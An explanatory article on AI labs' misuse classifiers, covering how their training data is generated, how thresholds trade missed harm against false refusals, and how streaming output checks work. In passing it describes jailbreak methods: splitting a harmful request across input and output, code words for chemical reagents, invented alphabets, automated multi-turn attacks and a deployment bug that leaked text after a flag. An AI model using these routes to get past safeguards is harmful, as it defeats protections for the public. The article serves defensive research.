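# Misuse-classifier papers from AI labs: training pipelines, computing cost and refusal rates

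## What a misuse classifier is and why labs publish figures on it

A misuse classifier is a program that an AI company runs alongside a chat model, called the guarded model, to catch requests for help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. The program scores each conversation for one defined kind of harm and can stop the reply if the score is high enough. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) all run such classifiers and have published accounts of how they work since the start of 2025.

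Those accounts report how much computing an extra check uses, how many ordinary requests it blocks, and how long paid attackers needed to get past it. AI companies rarely release such numbers, which are hard to interpret without some idea of how a chat service produces an answer.

### How a chat service answers a request

Software first splits the user's text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The model processes the input before it writes anything. This input includes the new message, the earlier conversation and usually instructions from the company that the user never sees. Because all of this text is available at the start, the model can process the tokens in parallel, so this stage is fairly quick even for a long document.

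Generating a reply is slower than processing the prompt because the model produces the reply one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats until the reply is complete. Most services show each token to the user as soon as it is generated, which is called streaming. For every token it processes or generates, the model also produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the user never sees.

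This sequence limits what a safeguard can do. Checking the input delays the first word of the reply, and checking the output delays the text unless the check keeps up with the model's writing. Each token also takes computing time to process, so having a second model read the same tokens adds to the total.

### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place to put a misuse classifier is in front of the model it guards, where it checks each request before the model replies. This is called an input classifier. An output classifier checks the reply instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used both. One language model screened users' messages, and another scored Claude's reply at each token and could stop it mid-sentence.

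A user can get past the input check by scattering a harmful question through a harmless-looking document, and can then get past the output check by asking for the answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the input that led to it.

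A classifier can also be built into the guarded model. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By contrast, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. Their probes check only the input, for requests to help with cyberattacks.

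*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Reflection AI, notes that probes, which take little compute, have tended to be less accurate on their own than classifiers built from full language models, which is why developers often pair the two. OpenAI uses a different pairing for biology and self-harm, without a probe. Small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content, and a slower reasoning model reviews it.

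### Why refusal training was not enough

Companies already train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but they have reason to add a separate guard because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In its post announcing *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic mentions some crude examples, such as very long prompts and text with odd capitalisation. It adds that researchers had described attacks of this general kind more than ten years earlier and that, to its knowledge, nobody had a fully robust deep-learning model in production. A year later, Kramár and colleagues also concluded that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough.

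Anthropic reported that Claude without classifiers blocked only 14% of a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts. These prompts were chosen for their strength, so the figure is weak evidence of how Claude handled plain harmful questions. It is still relevant because a determined attacker will use strong prompts.

Another practical advantage of a separate classifier is that the company can retrain it when a new attack appears, without changing the chat model. Classifiers can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks themselves. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and Sharma and colleagues present their classifiers as layers to add to refusal training, with each layer having its own weaknesses.

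The Anthropic papers concentrate on one sort of attack, the universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a person with little training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. One leaked answer is of limited use to such a person, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model without safeguards.

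This seems right for chemical and biological weapons, where production has many steps. It applies less well to cyberattacks, where one working piece of attack code may be enough. The definition has also shifted slightly. The earlier paper's standard is "the vast majority" of questions, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as "a majority". Readers comparing the two papers' attack results should check which standard each count uses.

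### Missed harm, false refusals and the threshold

A classifier can go wrong by letting a harmful request through (missed harm, or a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false refusal, or a false positive). It outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. That choice sets the balance between the two errors.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 10 harmful and 990 harmless, and runs one classifier at three different thresholds.

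| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1 | 99 |

The classifier is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 stops three more harmful requests and adds nine false refusals. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops one more harmful request and adds 89 false refusals. At 0.2 the classifier blocks 108 requests, and 99 of them are harmless, even though the false refusal rate is only 10%. This is because only one request in a hundred is harmful. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer on a real service, which makes the imbalance worse.

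A claim such as "our classifier catches 90% of attacks" is almost meaningless without the false refusal rate at the same threshold, because a classifier can catch nearly all attacks by refusing nearly all requests. Anthropic, for example, prioritized robustness in its first prototype, which would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

The labs also choose thresholds differently. Sharma and colleagues capped false refusals on several sets of harmless prompts, then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over content unrelated to cyberattacks. Alfano and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. The catch rates in these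 papers are therefore not comparable with one another.

A classifier's error rates also depend on the subject it covers. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests are hard to identify there. An attacker's request can look very much like one from an engineer defending the same network, and somewhat like ordinary programming. The scores for harmful and harmless requests then overlap more, so any threshold misses more harmful requests or flags more harmless ones.

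### Three requirements, and the reasons for publishing

Sharma and colleagues set out three requirements for a good safeguard. The first is robustness, meaning resistance to universal jailbreaks. The second is practical deployment, which means the classifier must not add too much computation or delay, must let responses stream and start promptly, and must keep false refusals low enough not to frustrate legitimate users. The third is flexibility, so that the company can extend the safeguard to new kinds of harm and styles of attack as they appear.

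Labs publish figures on computing cost and refusals to show that a misuse classifier is practical to deploy. Attack results alone would be enough to show that it is robust. Anthropic's 2025 prototype was robust, but Anthropic wrote that it refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so it might not have been practical to deploy. To show that a later version had solved these problems, the researchers reported that it needed 23.7% extra computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and they called it viable.

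A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, cited those same two figures as having limited the system's viability. Both papers can be right, since how much overhead is tolerable depends on the service and on the alternatives. Because "practical" is a judgement, the figures are more useful to readers than the word.

The researchers are also writing for other companies. Kramár and colleagues offer their paper as a case study for developers who want to deploy their own probes, and computing cost is one of the first things an engineer at another lab will want to know. When Anthropic published its plans for real-time classifiers in advance in October 2024, it likewise said it hoped organisations working on similar systems would find them useful.

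Labs also have a commercial interest in publishing these figures. A small computing overhead and a low refusal rate help sell a model, and the company reporting them chooses the traffic sample, the test prompts and the baseline. The figures shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it is worth checking what each percentage is a percentage of.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

Companies also need evidence about their classifiers for their own release decisions. Most large developers now have a frontier safety framework, a public document that states which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections they will add when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with such a document and lists deployment safeguards among the usual contents.

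The link to classifiers is clearest at Anthropic. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stricter protections, called the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, before the release of any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to show through red teaming (authorised attempts to break the system) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to extract seriously dangerous help with any consistency. If it could not, it had to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking replies or switching to a less capable model in the domain concerned, or else withdraw the model.

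Version 2.2 of the policy did not prescribe classifiers, but Anthropic (2026) says it developed its input and output classifiers to meet the standard, and it activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic also says some other companies have since built similar classifiers against biological weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, is more specific about classifiers and less strict about release. It includes a plan to keep classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which date from 2025. But the company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that discusses how well its protections work. The report does not have to include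 what those protections cost to run, so outsiders depend on the research papers for cost figures.

OpenAI and Google have comparable rules. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the higher "Critical" level for cyberattacks for the first time, which called for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) prepares a safety case, a written argument that others can assess, for models that reach one of its misuse thresholds. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April 2026.

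No framework relies on classifiers alone. Anthropic's 2024 plan combined them with access controls, slower monitoring after the fact and procedures for patching new jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats blocking safeguards as one layer among several. Still, the frameworks affect how the papers should be read, because a company that reports that its attackers found no universal jailbreak is both publishing a research result and supporting its own decision to release a product.

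### The publications, by date

Classifiers for chat models and related models predate the concern about weapons. In 2022, Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a system for moderating sexual, hateful and violent content and material on self-harm. The main publications on the systems used since then are listed below.

- August 2022: Markov and colleagues (OpenAI), *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*
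- February 2025: Sharma and colleagues (Anthropic), *Constitutional Classifiers*, with a company post that Anthropic extended later that month
- October 2025: OpenAI, on its gpt-oss-safeguard models and the internal Safety Reasoner
- January 2026: Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic), *Constitutional Classifiers++*
- January 2026: Kramár and colleagues (Google DeepMind), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*
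- 2026: Anthropic's launch material for Claude Fable 5
- September 2026: OpenAI, *Path to Astra*
- November 2026: Alfano and colleagues (Reflection AI), *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*
- November 2026: OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*

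## How the training data is made

To train a misuse classifier, a company needs many thousands of conversations labelled harmful or harmless. Genuine requests for help with a chemical weapon are presumably too rare for any company to collect enough of them from its own users. Anthropic has language models write examples instead. Sharma and colleagues described the process in 2025, and Anthropic's later classifiers use much the same one.

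A developer can also build a classifier without training data, by giving an ordinary language model written instructions and asking it whether a conversation breaks the rules. Sharma and colleagues began this way but switched to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a single task. Fine-tuning let them fix weaknesses as they found them and use a smaller, cheaper model. Adding worked examples to the instructions improved the version without fine-tuning, but each example made the instructions longer, and the result still did not match a smaller fine-tuned classifier.

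### Writing the constitution

The process starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary English of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Sharma and colleagues print the one they wrote for chemical weapons. Its harmful section is short and covers the stages of making and using chemicals restricted by an international treaty, as well as ways around the controls on buying them. The harmless section has more than a hundred entries. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for general readers, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals.

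Many of the harmless entries are about everyday chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking, batteries or soap. Others have no connection with chemistry, such as gardening advice and film reviews. The harmless entries also include phishing, Ponzi schemes and other crimes, because Sharma and colleagues trained this classifier to detect only one kind of misuse. Claude's own refusal training presumably covers other crimes, such as planning a bank robbery.

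A few entries, such as "accessing a college laboratory" and "developing release systems for a computer program", seem to be there because their wording resembles phrases on the harmful side. A classifier that relied on wording alone would misclassify them.

The constitution for Anthropic's first commercial classifier deployment, on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, had a different layout. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it sorted uses of the model into a prohibited group, a clearly permissible group, and a middle group that could be permissible but was relevant to the threats in question. At first it covered only biological weapons. Anthropic generated examples for all three groups but does not say how it labelled the middle group, where a classifier is most likely to block a legitimate biologist.

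Because the rules are plain text, a company can respond to a new threat by editing them and regenerating the data. The data is also reusable. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier trained in the standard way to read inputs also worked well as an exchange classifier, so they added no special training.

### Generating questions and answers

The next step uses an internal helpful-only model, which the company has trained to be helpful without training it to refuse. This model writes questions that span the categories in the constitution, along with both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model then removes any refusals, following written instructions.

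Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses a request or goes off topic, so refusals end up in the training data. If a refusal stays in the data with the label "harmful", the classifier learns to treat "I can't help with that" as a dangerous answer. Sharma and colleagues describe filtering out refusals as crucial.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, describes a classifier that anyone can download, built on Anthropic's method. The team used outside models to translate its English examples into other languages, and a model may refuse to translate a harmful one. The filter meant to remove these refusals looked for English phrases, so it missed one in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless example. The team then switched to a filter that compares the meaning of each text with 16 typical refusals in several languages.

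*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a comparable process for cyberattacks and chemical harm, and gives more of the figures. The researchers combined ten invented users with 200 scenarios and two categories, block and allow, and asked a model for 15 conversations per combination, or at most 60,000 in total. They had the replies in the "block" category comply with the request so that a classifier could learn to recognize harmful answers as well as harmful questions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation on six yes-or-no points to check that it fit the intended category.

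### Rewriting the examples

Text from a language model tends to be grammatical and direct, while attackers disguise what they want. Sharma and colleagues therefore rewrite the examples, changing their form but keeping their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, vary the background instructions that come before the conversation, and apply known jailbreaking techniques. They also combine these changes, so one question can appear in the data in many forms.

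Harmless examples need to be transformed in the same ways as harmful ones. In an early design, the *HaloGuard 1.0* team translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The team then translated harmful and harmless examples in matching numbers for each language. It applied the same rule to role-play framings, code blocks and simple encodings, so that the classifier could not use any of these to predict the label.

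Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained their input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, even if the coded message is harmless. Teaching Claude a made-up alphabet for a children's game, for example, counts as a harmful request. The rule made sense because the system's output classifier could not see the user's input and so could not have read a reply in a private code. The rule also affects people who use codes harmlessly, but there are probably few of them.

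### Adding machine-generated attacks

Rewriting covers only the disguises that researchers have thought of. To find others, Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks on questions from the synthetic data. The model first outlined a whole conversation, then filled in each stage, which produced long, multi-turn attacks. The researchers collected the successful attacks and showed the model examples of them on later attempts.

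Deciding which attacks had succeeded was harder than producing them. At first, the researchers kept an attack if another model judged the target system's answer harmful. Many of those answers did not address the original question, and training on all of them made the classifiers refuse too much and lowered their scores on automated tests. The researchers then added a check in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question, and they kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They also added a roughly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and innocent questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

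Automated red teaming improved the 2025 prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later classifier, which produced their published figures for computing cost and refusals. An appendix explains that the innocent questions were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. The paper's main text presents automated attacks as part of the method, so a reader could easily assume that those figures depend on them. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed automated red teaming among the ways to improve the training data in future.

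Better evidence supports a narrower use of generated attacks. When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on those. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) tests this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the share of attacks that succeeded in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

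The second half of the prompts came from the same red-teaming programme as the first, so the test measures performance on variations of known attacks more than on new ones. Anthropic reports elsewhere that the method helps less with attacks unlike those in the training data. The patch also raised the rate of wrongful blocks from 17.9% to 21.5% on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. To address this, Anthropic proposed generating additional harmless examples of advanced biology.

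### Why the harmless examples matter

That remedy follows from an experiment in the 2025 paper, in which Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list. The retrained classifiers still had plenty of ordinary harmless text from a separate pool, but the version trained with the harmless list was over 40% more robust.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they teach it to give harmless questions lower scores, which allows a lower threshold for refusal. The researchers compare classifiers at a fixed rate of false refusals. A classifier that gives harmless questions high scores needs a high threshold to stay within that rate, so it misses more attacks.

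Another possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that the classifier trained without the harmless list learned partly to tell one style of writing from another. A language model had written all its harmful examples, while its harmless ones came from the separate pool. To avoid this problem, the HaloGuard team gave both kinds of example the style of real prompts from public collections.

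In a follow-up experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed one part of the list at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, or harmful subjects outside chemistry. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. No single part mattered most for both classifiers. In preliminary tests, the researchers also reduced false refusals by finding subjects that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked, adding them to the list and retraining.

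For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues drew the separate pool from preference data, which records which of several replies people liked better. According to a footnote, the pool came from outside contractors and contained no production data. The researchers used real Claude.ai conversations for testing, to measure false refusals and estimate computing cost, but not for training. This protects customers' privacy, but contractors may not write as customers do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

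*HaloGuard 1.0* criticises Anthropic's method for using a single pool of harmless prompts. It distinguishes innocent prompts that resemble a harmful request, such as a fire investigator's question about how arson works, from everyday prompts that a classifier blocks for no obvious reason, and argues that each kind of error needs its own training examples. The criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic's harmless list already has separate parts for chemistry and for other subjects. But the HaloGuard team goes further by writing a harmless counterpart for every narrow type of harmful request. The counterpart has the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose, so a classifier cannot tell the two apart by looking for alarming words. The team puts both halves of a pair in either the training data or the test data, because a classifier trained on one might recognise the other.

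### How much data, and whether more helps

Sharma and colleagues do not give the size of their training set. The best indication is an early version that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of its roughly 70,000 prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The researchers made one training pass through the data, in about 2,200 batches of 32 prompts.

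| Data | Size | Harmful share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version | About 70,000 prompts | 50% | Biological weapons |
| Anthropic, 2025 chemical-weapons classifier | Not published | Not published | Chemical weapons |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,259,451 prompts | 35% | 29 kinds of harm, 46 languages |

HaloGuard's dataset is 18 times the size of Anthropic's early set, but it covers many more subjects. Divided evenly among its 29 kinds of harm, it would have about 43,000 prompts for each, fewer than Anthropic used for biological weapons alone. More than 60% of the records are translations. Harmless prompts close to a harmful subject make up 47.9% of the prompts, and general harmless text makes up another 17.2%.

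Sharma and colleagues published how their results changed with scale. Varying one thing at a time, they measured the share of harmful examples that a classifier caught at a fixed rate of false refusals. Among five classifiers trained on the same amount of data, the larger ones were steadily more robust. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack missing from their training. In a second experiment, classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially when they trained on larger portions of the data. In a third, which used a quarter of the data, adding more types of rewriting generally helped.

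These findings are useful to other developers, but the paper gives the amount of data only in relative terms, so readers cannot tell how many examples a given level of robustness requires. The output classifiers also did better on the supposedly unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, a result that overstates how well they handle new attacks. The researchers point out that only the users' inputs were disguised in new ways, so the replies were not really unfamiliar. They also suspect that those attacks made the guarded model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

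Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about 25% of the available conversations and found no benefit from adding the rest. This may be because a probe has far fewer parameters than a language model and so needs fewer examples.

The usual pipeline gives each conversation a hard label, harmful or harmless, according to the category it came from. The same researchers replaced these labels with scores from a larger classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. These scores, called soft labels, can show that a conversation is borderline. In a footnote, the researchers say that hard labels worked about as well. This suggests that the original labels were already fairly reliable and that developers can manage without a large classifier to copy from.

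### What Anthropic shares and what it leaves out

Anthropic's 2025 paper has an appendix of "missable tips" meant to help others reproduce the results. Besides filtering refusals, the researchers recommend confirming that each generated attack works on a helpful-only model. For testing, they suggest combining several jailbreaks in one prompt, including real traffic, and keeping tests that show when a new version has become vulnerable to an old attack. They also warn that grading answers with a checklist can lead to general knowledge being counted as usable instructions. They found that gradually changing the formula used to train the output classifier kept training stable.

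Another team would otherwise learn most of these lessons through failed experiments. The researchers say they have not tested all of them in controlled experiments. The paper also includes the full instructions for several of its classification and grading steps.

Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote at the start of the method that they left out certain details to keep the system secure. They print the constitution for chemical weapons but not the broader one used for the prototype that paid attackers tested. Anthropic's 2025 report on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 describes the three groups of uses but does not list what falls into them. It also omits the details of the threats, to avoid encouraging misuse. These reasons are plausible, since an attacker who knew which disguises the training data contained could concentrate on others. But security is a weaker explanation for leaving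 out the total amount and mix of the data, because the HaloGuard team published both for its own classifier.

### The unreleased model behind the pipeline

Another company could copy most of these steps but would have serious difficulty getting a helpful-only model, which Anthropic does not offer to customers through its ordinary service. That model writes the harmful questions and answers, and generates the attacks and the reference answers used to judge whether an attack has worked. A developer who used a normal chat model instead would probably have to throw away many refusals. The HaloGuard team found that such models can refuse even translation requests.

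*HaloGuard 1.0* trains a classifier that reads only what users write, so it needs harmful questions but not harmful answers, which are the hardest part to produce. A planned later version will also check replies, so it will need examples of dangerous answers. A classifier trained only on vague answers may not recognise an expert one, but including expert answers makes the training set more dangerous to store.

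Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as starting points for the classifier: one with only its initial training on large amounts of text, one with the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be only helpful. The first made the best classifier. They think the other two had learned ideas about harm that clashed with the constitution, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous. The pipeline therefore uses two models that Anthropic does not sell, a helpful-only model to write the examples and the initially trained Haiku to learn from them.

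## How classifiers read a reply while it is being written

Because replies are streamed as the guarded model writes them, an output classifier has to classify each reply before it is complete. This rules out the easiest design, which is to classify the whole reply once at the end.

### Why the check cannot wait

A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token reply. If the company checks the finished reply before showing any of it, the user looks at an empty screen for those 12 seconds. If the company shows the text as it arrives and checks it at the end, it can still delete the text from a web page, but the user may have already copied it, and a program connected to the service already has it. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier that checks replies sentence by sentence, adds that waiting for the full reply wastes computing on replies the system should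 have stopped early.

Some services accept one of these drawbacks. Microsoft offered approved customers of its Azure OpenAI Service a mode that sent text immediately instead of holding it for the content filters. It warned them that the filters' results would arrive late, so some harmful text could get through. OpenAI can instead delay the stream for a user who may be breaking its rules while it runs extra checks. If the reply fails them, the user sees none of it.

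A delay like OpenAI's is tolerable when it affects few users. To check replies to all users, a company needs a classifier that can process text as fast as the model generates it.

### How the 2025 output classifier scores each token

Sharma and colleagues built their output classifier by adding a value head to a language model. A value head is a small extra layer that turns the model's activations at each token into a single number. A standard formula converts that number into the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the probability passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. Because the estimate covers text not yet written, the classifier can in principle stop a reply before the dangerous details appear.

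The input classifier instead puts the conversation inside a template that ends with a question about harm and the first words of an answer, "The dialog was". The language model's prediction of the next words gives the verdict. The researchers tried both the template and the value head on inputs and on outputs, and the template was more accurate each time, with a larger advantage on inputs. They suggest that answering a question is closer to what the model learned in its original training, and that the template specifies what to look for. A value head also adds new parameters, which may fit the training examples too closely.

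Anthropic chose a value head for the output classifier, even though a template was more accurate, because the value head made streaming simpler to implement. It produces a score as soon as the classifier has processed a token. With a template, the system would presumably have to add the closing question again after every new token.

Each reply in the training data has a label, y, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

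loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, over every token t, of BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is −ln(p_t) for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. On a harmful reply, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts the text itself. Including it helps the model keep its general language ability as it specialises, and λ sets the weight of this term.

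One weakness of this formula is that every token gets the label of the whole reply. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two conversations that share a harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Training labels the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the loss is lowest when the classifier gives this harmless text a 0.5 probability of being harmful. *FreoStream* (2026), another paper on streaming classifiers, notes that they often block sensitive but harmless text and also miss some jailbreaks because they cannot see later tokens.

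### From per-token probability to cumulative maximum

The formula does not specify how to calculate p_t. The simplest choice is the value head's probability at token t. Another is the cumulative maximum, which is the highest probability so far. This reflects how a live system works, because it cannot take back a decision to stop, so later low scores make no difference once one score has passed the threshold.

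The following example uses an invented reply of five tokens and a threshold of 0.6.

| Token | Value head's probability | Equal blend of the two | Cumulative maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The system stops the stream at token 3 with either column, but the training loss differs. If the reply is harmless, the total binary cross-entropy is 2.40 with the value head's probabilities and 3.94 with the cumulative maximum, which counts the false alarm at token 3 again at tokens 4 and 5. If the reply is harmful, the cumulative maximum reduces the total from 6.39 to 4.98, because lower scores after token 3 no longer add to the loss. The cumulative maximum therefore trains the classifier to raise its score only when it is confident, and Sharma and colleagues found that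 this improved performance.

The drawback is that the last three values in the final column all come from token 3, so training on them adjusts the classifier's score at that token but not at tokens 4 and 5. Early in training, when the scores are still poor, the highest one may fall on an irrelevant word. The researchers warn that this can make training unstable.

Their solution was to move gradually from one method to the other:

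p_t = (1 − ω) × (probability at token t) + ω × (highest probability so far)

The weight ω starts at 0, so at first every token contributes to training. It rises steadily over the first three-quarters of training until it reaches 1, after which only the cumulative maximum counts. The "equal blend" column in the table shows the values when ω is 0.5.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried the cumulative maximum and this gradual version on probes and found that a different formula worked better. They did not repeat the comparison on classifiers built from full language models, so the 2025 method may still suit those.

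### Harmful text that appears before the stop

A classifier may not flag a harmful reply until after the user has seen the harmful part. Anthropic's main automated tests in 2025 scored complete replies, so an attack could count as blocked even when the flag would have come too late.

Sharma and colleagues separately tested how often users would see harmful text before the output classifier stopped a reply. They took about 10,000 complete replies to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.70%. If the output classifier had blocked a reply, they cut it at the first token to pass the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared this text with a helpful-only model's answer to the harmful question. It classified 117 of the shortened replies as harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

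That percentage makes late stops look rarer than they are, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier blocked before any reply appeared. The share with harmful text must be higher among replies that the output classifier stopped partway, but the researchers do not report how many there were.

The 117 late stops are better compared with the roughly 330 attempts that the system failed to block. Even if all of those attempts produced harmful answers, the late stops would account for about a quarter of the total failures. Counting late stops as failures lowers the share of blocked attempts from 96.7% to about 95.5%. This is still a good result, but the timing of a stop matters enough that a test should measure it. In their 2026 tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues again counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply.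 They acknowledge in a footnote that this may understate the attackers' success.

The 2025 test was also based on the assumption that the stream would stop exactly where the classifier flagged it. That did not always happen when Anthropic red-teamed its earlier prototype. One participant submitted what looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a deployment error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. That is roughly 100 English words, enough for several steps of a set of instructions.

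Sharma and colleagues blame the error on the deployment code and do not count the report as a universal jailbreak. This is fair in a test of the classifier, which had recognised the harmful text. But the flaw was just as useful to an attacker as a mistake by the classifier would have been, so the code that delivers the reply is part of the safeguard.

Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They report that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, call reliable infrastructure "a security requirement", and recommend testing the whole system end to end. They credit 14 of the paper's 29 authors with work on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, which gives some idea of the engineering involved.

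### Reading the reply together with the request

Classifying the input and output separately failed because an attacker could split the harmful meaning between them so that neither looked dangerous alone. The 2026 exchange classifier first classifies the user's prompt, as an input classifier does. Once the guarded model starts to reply, the same classifier scores the new tokens in batches, using the whole conversation up to that point.

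Reading the reply also helps catch requests that an attacker has broken into pieces and hidden in a longer document. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable after the guarded model starts to answer. To follow the attacker's instructions, the model puts the pieces back together, and the result often resembles the coded messages that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. Attackers found serious weaknesses less often in the exchange classifier than in the earlier pair of classifiers, though it used about 50% more computation.

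The 2025 template may help explain why Anthropic could reuse its input classifier for this job. The template already covered messages from both the user and the assistant, "including any partial or truncated responses". If the exchange classifier uses a similar template, the system has to add the closing question each time it computes a score, which would be a good reason to score tokens in batches instead of one at a time.

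Cunningham and colleagues do not give the batch size. With larger batches, the user may see more harmful text before the classifier scores it and the reply stops. The company could withhold each batch until the classifier approves it, but the reply would then arrive in bursts.

*SentGuard* checks a reply one whole sentence at a time. In its tests, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A two-sentence delay matters more for chemistry than for insults, because two sentences of chemistry could contain the one detail an attacker needs.

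Scoring in batches would take a great deal of computation if the classifier had to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch. Suppose the prompt is 10,000 tokens long and the classifier scores a 600-token reply in batches of 20. It checks the prompt once and the growing reply 30 times. If it starts from the beginning at every check, it processes about 319,000 tokens in total.

The system can avoid most of this work by storing the results for earlier tokens in a prompt cache and processing only the latest batch. This works because these language models process text from left to right, so the results for earlier tokens do not change when new ones arrive. In the example, the classifier then processes 10,600 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as it would without the cache. The closing question, if there is one, would add some tokens at each check. Cunningham and colleagues say that caching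 makes the method feasible without significant overhead.

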